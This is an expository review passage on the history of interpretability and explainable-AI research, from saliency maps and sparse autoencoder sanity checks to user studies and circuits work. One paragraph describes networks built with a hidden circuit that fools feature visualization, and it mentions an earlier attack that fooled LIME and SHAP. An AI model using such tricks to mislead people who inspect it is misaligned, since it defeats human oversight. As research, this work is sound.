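Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, looked at what happens when someone runs several explanation methods on the same prediction. One of their measures is feature agreement:

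|top_k(A) ∩ top_k(B)| / k,

where top_k(A) is the set of the k features that method A ranks highest. Suppose A explains a loan decision by income, debts and age, in that order, and B by debts, income and postcode. With k = 3, feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement, which also requires a feature to hold the same position in both lists, is 0. Other measures check whether the methods agree on a feature's sign.

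"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" (2022) compared six explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on tables, text and images. The methods often disagreed, and the data scientists surveyed for the paper tended to resolve the disagreements by rules of thumb.

Two methods can disagree and both be correct. In the saturation example, where a score stops rising once the input reaches 1, the gradient at an input of 2 is 0 and integrated gradients give 1. The gradient measures the effect of a small further change, while integrated gradients measure the effect of the whole input. But a loan applicant who gets two different lists of reasons has no way of knowing that both may be correct.

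### Rudin's case against post hoc explanation

*Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (Rudin, 2019) makes an argument that does not depend on any particular test. If an explanation matched the black box on every input, it would be an equivalent model, and the black box would be unnecessary. If it matches on 90 percent of inputs, it is wrong about the other 10 percent, and a user can't tell which those are.

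Rudin objected that saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, the maps for a photograph of a husky look much the same whether they explain the class "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute".

Rudin's alternative is an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough that people can follow directly how it reaches a prediction. One such model predicts whether a defendant in Florida will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that may draw on more than 130 pieces of information. A defendant can check the model's prediction for mistakes, such as a wrong number of prior offences.

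Rudin proposed that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her strongest evidence that interpretable models can meet this condition came from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or prior offences. For images, her group had built networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, but nobody had an interpretable substitute for a large language model.

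Rudin has since acknowledged this limit in *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026). Her co-authors include Himabindu Lakkaraju, who worked on both the disagreement study and the attack on LIME and SHAP. The group still prefers interpretable models where feasible, but accepts that post hoc methods are often the only tools available for language models. It asks researchers to define what an explanation is for before inventing more methods.

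Many practitioners seem to have changed little. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, and 70.6 percent had used feature attribution, with 16 different techniques between them. When explaining their choice of technique, 52.9 percent cited ease of implementation or good documentation, and only 29.4 percent cited rigorous research backing. Nearly a quarter had not checked faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample is small, but it suggests that the tests influenced what researchers wrote more than which tools people picked.

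### How "mechanistic interpretability" got its name

Olah has explained the name several times. Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint two of his social media posts from 2024, slightly shortened. In one, he wrote that he introduced the term to distinguish his work on circuits from other work "circa 2018, notably saliency maps". He wanted the distinction because many colleagues at Google Brain were "deeply skeptical of things like saliency maps". After starting the interpretability team at OpenAI, he used the term for the team's goal, to "understand how the weights of a neural network map to algorithms". He thought it had since become an umbrella term.

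The other post describes a walk with a senior colleague shortly before Olah left Google Brain. The colleague, who had been "so turned off by saliency maps", told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted such people to realize that he was doing something different and to "give it a second look".

He gave a similar account in a November 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). After describing saliency maps as work he would not call mechanistic, he said "we started using the term mechanistic interpretability to try to draw that divide".

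In the same interview he said that a saliency map might show which part of a picture made a network answer "dog", if somebody found a principled way to draw it, but it would not reveal the algorithm that produced the answer. In the case of the nine-pixel classifier, the saliency map marks four pixels, while the weights show that the classifier compares the vertical pixels with the horizontal ones.

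The public record fits this account. *Zoom In*, which Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, set out in 2020 to understand the "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". In 2021, Anthropic researchers defined the work explicitly, comparing it to a programmer reconstructing source code from a compiled program.

### Did the saliency results cause the split?

Olah's testimony is the best evidence that they did. He chose the name, and his three statements from 2024 agree with one another, but they recall events from about six years earlier. In his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Olah told the story of the blunt colleague without mentioning saliency maps. He may have left out a detail, but the link between the colleague's remark and saliency maps appears only in the later telling.

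He also does not mention the randomization test or any other published result in his statements. He describes distrust among his colleagues. The tests may have caused some of that distrust, but the distrust could equally have prompted the tests, since several of their authors worked at Google Brain.

The dates make it less likely that the test results alone led Olah to turn from attribution to features. He and his co-authors published *Feature Visualization* in November 2017, eleven months before the full paper on randomization tests. The earliest critical papers, on fragile and input-dependent maps, had come out only weeks before or in the same month. In March 2018, after those papers had appeared, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* still combined feature visualization with attribution.

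The authorship of the tests is just as much of a problem for the claim. Kim helped write both the paper on shifted inputs and the one on randomized weights, so she knew the results well. She had worked in the same laboratory as Olah, and she went on to develop better tests with Adebayo. She and Olah had the same evidence but went in different directions, so something else must have influenced at least one of them.

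The poor reputation of saliency maps probably explains why Olah needed a new name for his work, but it explains much less about why he did it. His own argument suggests that he wanted to know which algorithm a network runs, and even a saliency map that passed every test wouldn't show this. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, likewise distinguish mechanistic interpretability by its ambition to reverse-engineer networks completely and by its concern with safety.

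The boundary the name was meant to draw has also become less clear. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that gradient-based attribution has returned as a mechanistic tool. Activation patching replaces an internal activation a with its value a′ from another run and measures the effect on an output score S. Doing this for every activation is slow, so researchers estimate the effects with (a′ − a) · ∂S/∂a, which is gradient times input with a difference in place of the input. They can check the estimate by carrying out some of the replacements, whereas most users of saliency maps had no comparable check.

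### The same demand on neurons

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, then at Facebook's AI research laboratory, argued that saliency maps and studies of single neurons both rely on appealing examples and intuition, and that researchers should instead state hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. For example, a picture of a neuron that responds to cats is no evidence that the network needs that neuron to recognize cats.

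They had run such an experiment themselves. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), they measured how strongly a neuron prefers one class with

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest its average for all the others. They then trained networks with a penalty on this number. If networks relied on class-selective neurons, the penalty should have hurt accuracy. In one image classifier, reducing selectivity raised test accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. In another, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without any loss.

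This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a "cat neuron" as the place where a network recognizes cats. It is less damaging to circuits research, which often dealt with neurons that detect curves or edges and need not prefer any class. Some months earlier, *Zoom In* had also proposed a way to falsify its claims by checking whether somebody who understands a circuit can predict what happens when its weights change. Olah later described a stricter test, in which his team wrote a curve-detecting circuit from scratch. Still, these checks covered small parts of one network, and *Zoom In*'s wider claims about features went well beyond them.

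### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

NLP interpretability researchers had faced the problem of random baselines early on. They used probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property such as part of speech from a model's activations. As Saphra and Wiegreffe recount, many probes appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed giving every word an arbitrary label and checking whether a probe could learn those labels too. If it can, its success on the real task may reflect the probe's own ability to learn more than it reflects what the model encodes.

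Mechanistic researchers met the issue again with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates a model's activation vector x as

x ≈ Σ z_j d_j,

where each d_j is a learned direction and most of the strengths z_j are zero for any given input. Researchers call the learned units latents and hope that each corresponds to one feature of the model. Since there may be tens of thousands of latents, they usually have a language model describe and grade them.

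Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the 2018 idea to this procedure, and their revised paper cites the original test. They used the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on five versions:

- The normal trained model
- A model with all weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
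- The same, but with the trained word embeddings left in place
- The model as it was before any training
- A control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise for every word, so that the same word never had the same vector twice

They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. A language model described what activated each latent, then judged whether the words marked in passages of text fitted that description.

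The grades for the trained and random models were similar, and far from those of the control, across model sizes and layers. Standard measures of autoencoder quality showed a broadly similar pattern. More training data and different autoencoder sizes did not change the result. Even though a very small autoencoder reconstructed the activations clearly worse, the grades for its latents hardly changed.

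The latents did differ between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if the model were building more abstract features. In random models it stayed low, because most latents responded to one word or fragment. One fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the name of a lighting company. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different words and still got good descriptions.

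A random network can produce single-word latents because it always turns the same word into the same starting vector. Later random layers scramble these vectors but do not make them identical, so an autoencoder can still separate them. Yona and Greenfeld's objection to the saliency test also applies here, because the input contains structure that both the trained and the random network pass on. In 2023, Anthropic researchers had already found many single-word features in a one-layer model with random weights, and could make little sense of the other features.

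According to a second-hand summary in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, other mechanistic researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, accepted the result but disputed its scope, attributing it partly to the automated grading. The "Stark" latent supports their view. The language model described it as detecting nouns for people or entities with authority over something, which has little to do with what it detects.

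Heap and colleagues also narrowed their claim. The first version of their paper, titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, suggested that the method gave limited insight into what a model computes. The revised version attributes the problem to average grades and says that autoencoders may capture more from trained models. That seems right, since a simple measure of spread was enough to tell the models apart.

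### Randomizing the autoencoder

In a follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. The data had 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 percent of the variance in the data. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all common ones, and the best recovered 43 percent. A good reconstruction therefore does not show that an autoencoder has found the right features.

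They then trained autoencoders on a small version of Google's Gemma 2 language model, leaving the model's weights unchanged and holding parts of each autoencoder at or near random values. The "frozen decoder" version kept the directions d_j random. The "frozen encoder" version kept random the patterns that determine which latents respond to an input. The "soft-frozen decoder" version allowed the directions to change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

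In the main comparison, the randomized versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained versions. When a single latent was used to identify a concept, such as the language of a text, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. In the causal editing test, researchers change latents to alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving other facts about Paris intact. The randomized versions scored 0.73 on this test and the fully trained versions scored 0.72.

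These numbers look worse for sparse autoencoders than they are, because the soft-frozen version still has considerable freedom to learn. The model's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a feature it was originally unrelated to.

Training made a clear difference on some measures when compared with the fully frozen versions, which are the stricter comparison. In one type of autoencoder, full training explained 85 percent of the variance, against 58 percent with a frozen decoder and 60 percent with a frozen encoder. On causal editing, a frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 and full training about 0.72 to 0.74. But a frozen decoder could match full training at identifying a concept from a single latent, with a score of 0.70, where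 guessing gives 0.50. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will line up with almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not of sparse autoencoders themselves, and suggest that designers of new autoencoders report how far they outperform the frozen versions.

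## What did explainable AI learn from studying users?

A randomization test, which involves no users, can expose an explanation that has little to do with the model, but it can't show whether a sound explanation helps people make better decisions. From about 2018, researchers in explainable AI ran experiments and interviews to find out. They presented much of this work at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, and at FAT* (now FAccT), a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The results were mostly disappointing. People who saw how a model worked often made no better decisions than people who didn't, and were sometimes worse at correcting its mistakes.

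### How people explain things to each other

Several of these researchers took up the complaint that most work in their field relied on researchers' intuitions about what makes a good explanation, as Miller (2017) wrote in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. The people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what would help a layperson, a situation that Tim Miller and his colleagues had compared to inmates running the asylum. Critics still cite that comparison, for instance in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025).

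Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew four conclusions:

- Explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they don't mention the alternative.
- They are selective. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event and pick out one or two causes, with some bias.
- Causes satisfy people better than probabilities do. A statistical pattern explains little unless something explains the pattern.
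- Explaining is social. The explainer adapts the explanation to what the other person seems to believe already.

One rejected loan applicant may want to know why the bank refused them but accepted a neighbour with the same salary. Another may want to know why the bank refused them this year but accepted them last year. They need different answers, but a feature attribution gives both the same kind of list. Integrated gradients compare the input with a baseline, such as a black image, but people who ask why a network classified a photograph as it did rarely have that comparison in mind.

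Miller wrote about everyday explanations of particular events, not scientific theories. If he is right that people expect an explanation to select a few causes, a complete account of a network's computation would be a poor explanation for most users, even if every detail were correct.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, drew on much the same literature. They argued that methods such as LIME produce simplified models of a system rather than explanations in the everyday sense, and compared these models to Newtonian physics. Newton's laws are accurate enough for most engineering, but GPS needs corrections from general relativity. A simplified model can mislead anyone who doesn't know where it stops working.

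They illustrate this with an example from Miller. Someone hears that a creature has six legs and four wings and takes it for a bee. If it has three wings, it is probably a bee that has lost one. If it has two, it may well be a fly. It would need both eight legs and no wings to be taken for a spider. A linear explanation has to give wings a single weight, which implies that losing two wings matters exactly twice as much as losing one, however many legs the creature has.

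Mittelstadt and his co-authors still saw a use for simplified models, because an expert who knows such a model's limits can use it to answer many "what if" questions, which an explanation of one decision can't do. They recommended interactive methods for people affected by a decision, to make the outcome easier to contest.

### What users asked, and who got answers

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Sarah Miller (2020) tried to find out what users want to know. They interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM, nearly all of whom worked on different products, and discussed nine types of question with them, including "why", "why not", "what if" and questions about the training data. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine types. Some of the rest were about how the system would change over time, what a term meant, or what other users had experienced.

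The practitioners often ranked questions about a single decision highest, and said that users asked them mainly after a surprising result. That fits Miller's claim about contrast. The available methods answered "why" questions but not "why not" questions. One practitioner working on a sales inventory tool complained that LIME would attribute poor sales of a pair of trousers to their boot cut without showing whether a skinny cut would sell.

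A counterfactual explanation could answer that. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, describe it as the closest input c that gets a different answer from the original input x:

minimize d(x, c) subject to f(c) ≠ f(x),

where f is the classifier and d a measure of distance. A rejected applicant might learn that the bank would have granted the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher. The closest input may be impossible in practice, though, and it is unclear which measure of distance to use. Nor did IBM's practitioners report much demand. They mentioned only three user questions of the "what if" kind and did not rank them high. Liao and colleagues thought users might ask more of them once they knew that products could answer.

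Some users did not want an explanation of the model. A designer of a decision-support tool for doctors said that doctors disliked hearing how the system reached its recommendation. They wanted a published study that matched their patient, with the relevant statements from it. The designer said the black box "kind of" disappeared when the tool presented evidence the way a doctor would. That is a good result for the product, but doctors' satisfaction is no evidence that the software weighs evidence as they do.

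These are designers' reports about users, all from one company. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić et al., 2021) later turned the list of questions into a procedure in which designers choose the XAI method according to users' questions. Liao and colleagues tried it on a tool for predicting adverse events in healthcare.

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organizations to learn who was receiving explanations in practice. About 20 of them were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools. Feature attribution was the most common method, and no interviewee reported deploying a method that explains a model as a whole. The paper lists eight deployed uses, of which five served machine-learning engineers, three served professionals such as loan officers and content moderators, and none served the person whose loan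 or insurance was at stake.

Engineers did find the explanations useful. One company trained a model to detect raised cheeks, and heat maps showed that it relied on the mouth, because people's cheeks rise when they smile. Showing explanations to customers was harder. An insurer hoped to tell drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and mostly returned unusual drivers who had influenced everybody's premiums. Other organizations worried that explanations might reveal private training data.

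Organizations also tended to treat the judgement of domain experts as the standard for a correct explanation. One organization compared several methods and found that LIME's explanations did not match human intuition. But an odd explanation may accurately describe a faulty model, as with the cheek detector. Screening out explanations that experts find strange therefore favors plausibility over faithfulness.

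### An experiment with apartment prices

Interviews show what people want from explanations, but researchers need experiments to measure whether explanations help. In a typical experiment, participants make predictions or decisions with a model's help, and the researchers vary how much of the model the participants can see.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four such experiments with 3,800 online participants in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Some had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Some could see the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, another group had no model. The apartments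 were the same for everyone and, with one exception, so were the predictions, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

After ten practice apartments, each participant with a model went through twelve more. They guessed what the model would predict (u_m), saw its prediction (m), and then gave their own estimate of the price (u_a). With a as the actual price, this gives three measures:

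- Simulation error, |m − u_m|, which is small if the participant can anticipate the model
- Deviation, |m − u_a|, which is small if the participant follows the model
- Prediction error, |a − u_a|, which is small if the participant's final estimate is good

The last two apartments were traps. Both models added $350,000 to the predicted price for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, so the second and third bathrooms alone raised the prediction by $700,000.

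People who could see the weights of the two-input model were best at anticipating its predictions. Lipton called this simulatability, and it was the clearest benefit of transparency in these experiments. The benefit depends on the model being small. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested 1,000 people on similar tasks and found that accuracy fell as the number of arithmetic operations rose.

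People who could anticipate the model did not use it better. On ordinary apartments, those who saw the simple, transparent model followed it no more closely than those who had the eight-input black box. Both groups would have done better on average by copying the model's predictions than by adjusting them. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights corrected the model's inflated price less than people who could not.

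The researchers then looked for the reason. They first repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, in case New York prices had confused people, and got closely similar results. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants gave their own estimates for all twelve apartments before they heard about the model, and revised them afterwards. From the first estimate u₁ and the revised estimate u₂, the researchers calculated the weight of advice:

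|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|.

Someone who first guesses $1 million, sees the model predict $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has given the model a weight of 0.5. Again, there was no significant difference between the weight people gave the simple, transparent model and the weight they gave the complex black box. But this time, people who saw the model's own weights corrected the inflated prices about as well as everyone else.

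Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that a screen full of numbers had kept people in the earlier experiments from noticing the odd apartment, whereas making their own estimate first had forced them to look at it. They tested this on 800 more people by telling some of them that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights again made corrections worse among people who weren't told this, but made no significant difference among those who were. This fits their explanation, information overload, although they did not measure overload directly.

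It also suggests some simple remedies, such as flagging unusual cases, asking for the user's own estimate first, or hiding the weights until the user asks for them. The participants were laypeople using one kind of model for one task, so an auditor with a week to study the same weights might well benefit from seeing them.

### Do explanations make a better team?

Earlier studies had reported that an AI's explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) re-examined these studies in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and noticed that the AI alone would have done better than the people working with it.

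| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting income category (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition (accuracy) | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Estimating apartment prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

When an AI is more accurate than people at a task, they do best by copying it, so anything that persuades them to copy it will look helpful. Bansal and colleagues wanted tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 online workers and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. The workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent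 of the law questions, close to people's unaided accuracy in pilot studies.

Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer, or the words for both possible answers, or switched between the two formats depending on the AI's confidence. In another condition, one of the researchers chose the phrases to highlight. For the law questions, no automatic method worked, so the researchers wrote short arguments for the answers. A bonus for high accuracy gave participants a reason not to copy the AI blindly.

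On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82 percent and the AI alone scored 84 percent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89 percent, and those who also saw the highlighted words scored 88 percent, which was not significantly different. The book reviews and law questions gave the same result, and explanations from a human expert did no better than LIME's.

On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews, so a gain of one percentage point on those cancels a loss of about five points on the other 8. Average accuracy can therefore hide a serious loss on the cases that a human is there to catch. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong, possibly because its errors were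 easy to spot and people had learned to rely on it less.

Nothing here beat the confidence score either, though IBM's practitioners had repeatedly dismissed such scores as too hard to act on. In both sets of reviews, seven of the AI's eight errors were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. Whether people found an explanation useful was also a poor guide to how accurate they were when using it. On the beer reviews, 53 percent found the human expert's explanations useful and only 38 percent found LIME's useful in the same format, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

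Marco Tulio Ribeiro, one of LIME's inventors, was a co-author, so the finding is unlikely to reflect hostility towards the method. With 100 people per condition, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, and highlighted words are only one form of explanation. Still, the finding is strong evidence against the assumption that explanations reliably help people notice when an AI is wrong.

### Data scientists and planted errors

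Online workers may lack the training to use an explanation, so Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied professionals in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use an explanation tool, then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience.

The data came from the 1994 US census, and a model predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. The researchers planted common errors in the data. For instance, they changed the age of 10 percent of the high earners to 38, the average for the whole dataset, as can happen when software fills in missing values. The model's predictions then jumped at age 38. Each data scientist had one of two tools. One was SHAP, and the other displayed a generalized additive model (GAM), an inherently interpretable model of the form

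f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …,

which adds up a separate curve for each input.

The data scientists found an average of 2.5 of the six problems. Four of the 11 noticed the jump at 38, and only one noticed that the data listed federal employees under three different names. Even so, they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump, could not explain it, and accepted it because the tool "clearly shows it". Another reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

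In Kaur and colleagues' survey, about half of the respondents saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important input seemed the most important. These respondents were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less inclined to consider it ready for use. Across all conditions, about two thirds of respondents leaned towards deploying it. Only 5.6 percent could accurately describe what the scores in the chart for a single prediction meant. People who had used machine learning for longer were somewhat better at reading the charts and more reluctant to deploy the model.

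Respondents also read the GAM's charts more accurately than SHAP's and with less effort. This somewhat supports Rudin's preference for inherently interpretable models, but the tools drew their charts differently, and one co-author, Rich Caruana, had helped develop GAMs for healthcare.

### Testing people and inspecting models

The two-input apartment model is about as transparent as a model can be, since anyone can read its weights and work out every prediction by hand. Yet Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues needed an experiment to discover that showing people the weights made them worse at correcting the price of an apartment with too many bathrooms. Even with a perfect description of a large network, researchers would still need experiments to learn how showing it to people affects their judgment.

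The researchers had found the model's weakness by inspecting it, however. They saw the large weight for bathrooms and realized that the model would give an absurd price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. They made up such an apartment because their data contained none on which both models made the same bad prediction. They remarked that this would have been harder with a black box. Safety-motivated researchers hoped to find weaknesses the same way in networks far too large to read at a glance.

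Establishing whether an explanation is faithful also requires inspection. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, a researcher picked out persuasive phrases without checking whether the classifier had used them, and participants liked these explanations better than LIME's. Measuring how people respond to an explanation, or even how well they decide with it, does not show whether it describes the model correctly.

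Some studies combine the two approaches. Kaur and colleagues planted faults for others to find, as Olah's team did in its auditing game, but they tested working data scientists instead of interpretability researchers. They also observed that research on interpretability in machine learning and in human-computer interaction had developed somewhat independently, so in 2020 explainable AI was itself divided between people who invented methods and people who tested them on users.

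## What did circuits research do differently?

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk about convolutional networks that classify images, Olah (2020) asked whether anyone could reverse engineer a neural network, and said that interpretability research generally doesn't try to. He compared a network to a computer program whose variables have no names. A reader has to work out what each variable stands for before making sense of the code that connects them. The neurons are the variables and the weights are the code, so he planned to understand all the neurons first and then the weights between them.

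In *Zoom In*, his team also suggested borrowing from natural science to evaluate interpretability work, instead of relying on the usual proposals of benchmarks and user studies. Researchers would make small, experimentally refutable claims about one particular network, whether or not the claims helped any user.

### Pictures of what a neuron responds to

The first step relied heavily on feature visualization, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, also call activation maximization. A program starts with an image of random noise, computes how each pixel affects a chosen unit's activation, changes all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats. This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The goal is the image

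x* = argmax over x of [a(x) − λR(x)],

where a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty on unnatural-looking images and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The unit can be a neuron at one position, a whole channel or the score for a class.

Neuron V in the nine-pixel classifier shows why the penalty matters. If the starting noise activates V at all, the program darkens the pixels above and below the centre and whitens those to the left and right. The other five pixels have a weight of 0, so they keep their random values. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels would smooth them out, but their final appearance would then come from the penalty, not from V.

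In a large network, optimization without a penalty mostly produces noise that activates the unit strongly and looks like nothing to a person. *Feature Visualization* sorts the remedies into three families:

- Penalizing fine-grained noise, which also suppresses genuine edges
- Shifting, rotating or resizing the image at random before each step, so that only sturdy patterns survive
- Searching only among images that a second model, trained on real photographs, can produce

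The third gives the most realistic pictures, but it can be hard to tell which details come from the second model. For their own pictures, Olah and his co-authors used 2,560 steps, with random shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees.

One picture per unit can still mislead. For one unit in GoogLeNet, the picture showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the top of a dog's head. The researchers then generated several pictures at once, optimising them to differ from each other. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to fur. Photographs that activated it supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Olah and his colleagues call such units polysemantic because they respond to several unrelated things.

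### Testing the pictures on people

Photographs that activate a neuron can leave it unclear what the neuron responds to. A photograph of a dog also contains grass, a collar and perhaps an owner, and the neuron could be responding to any of these. In a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah argued that everything in an optimized image is there because it made the neuron fire. That is slightly too strong, since the penalty also shapes the image, but it is a testable claim about what people can learn from the pictures.

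In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) showed people reference images for a unit and asked which of two new photographs activated it strongly. People were right 82 percent of the time with optimized images from Olah's method and 92 percent of the time with ordinary photographs that activated the unit strongly. Guessing gives 50 percent. With only one reference image, the figures were 65 and 73 percent.

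Photographs had an advantage here because the test images were also photographs, so people could match them by general resemblance without knowing what the unit responded to. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore tested whether people understood what caused a unit to activate. They covered one of two patches of a photograph and had people predict which patch would change the unit's activation more. Without any reference images, people got about 60 percent right, presumably because the main object in a photograph is a sensible guess. Optimized images raised this to roughly 67 percent, but photographs did about equally well, so the experiment gave no sign that optimized images provided the special causal insight they were made for.

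In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues asked whether feature visualizations could be wrong. They built networks in which a unit behaves normally on photographs, but a small added circuit detects the artificial images that optimization produces and makes the unit respond to something else, so the resulting picture can show whatever the builder chooses. Slack and colleagues had used the same trick against LIME and SHAP, but here the detector was inside the network. Geirhos and colleagues also found that an unmodified network processed optimized images very differently from photographs, and they proved that feature visualization can't be reliable for networks in general without strong assumptions about them. Two of the co-authors, Been Kim and Blair Bilodeau, had also worked on the impossibility theorems for feature attribution.

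These results are a serious problem for anyone who identifies a neuron from its picture alone. Olah's team used the pictures mainly as memorable names for neurons and as one kind of evidence among several.

### From neurons to the answer

A picture of what a neuron responds to doesn't show whether the neuron mattered for a particular answer. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* joined feature visualization to attribution to fill this gap. Olah and Satyanarayan estimated the contribution of neuron j to a class score S as

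a_j · ∂S/∂a_j,

where a_j is the neuron's activation. This is gradient times input, applied to a hidden layer instead of to pixels. For the vertical bar in the nine-pixel classifier, V contributes 2 · 1 = 2 to the "vertical" score and H contributes 0.

Olah and Satyanarayan placed each neuron's picture next to its number. For "Labrador retriever", the display could show that a floppy-ear detector had raised the score, where in the photograph it had fired, and which earlier detectors had activated it, instead of marking the pixels that mattered. They argued that a single pixel is a poor unit of explanation because its meaning depends heavily on the pixels around it.

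Circuits researchers knew that attribution had problems and cited the early criticism of saliency maps. They argued that neighbouring layers are related almost linearly, so multiplying an activation by a gradient gives nearly the right answer. Over many layers, the estimate depends more on the path chosen from the baseline to the input. They thought this was less serious for high-level features than for pixels, but they based that view on experience with their own tools.

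The displays also contained too much, because a layer has hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of neurons. Olah and Satyanarayan therefore used matrix factorization to merge neurons that fire together into a few groups. The groups fit only one image and must be recomputed for the next. Olah and Satyanarayan called the interfaces speculative and did not test whether they helped users understand a network better.

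### Three claims

Two years later *Zoom In* left interfaces aside and made three claims about networks themselves:

- Features are the basic units of neural networks. Each corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, and often to a single neuron.
- Weights connect features into circuits, and people can study these rigorously too.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

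The article calls the claims speculative and compares them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong.

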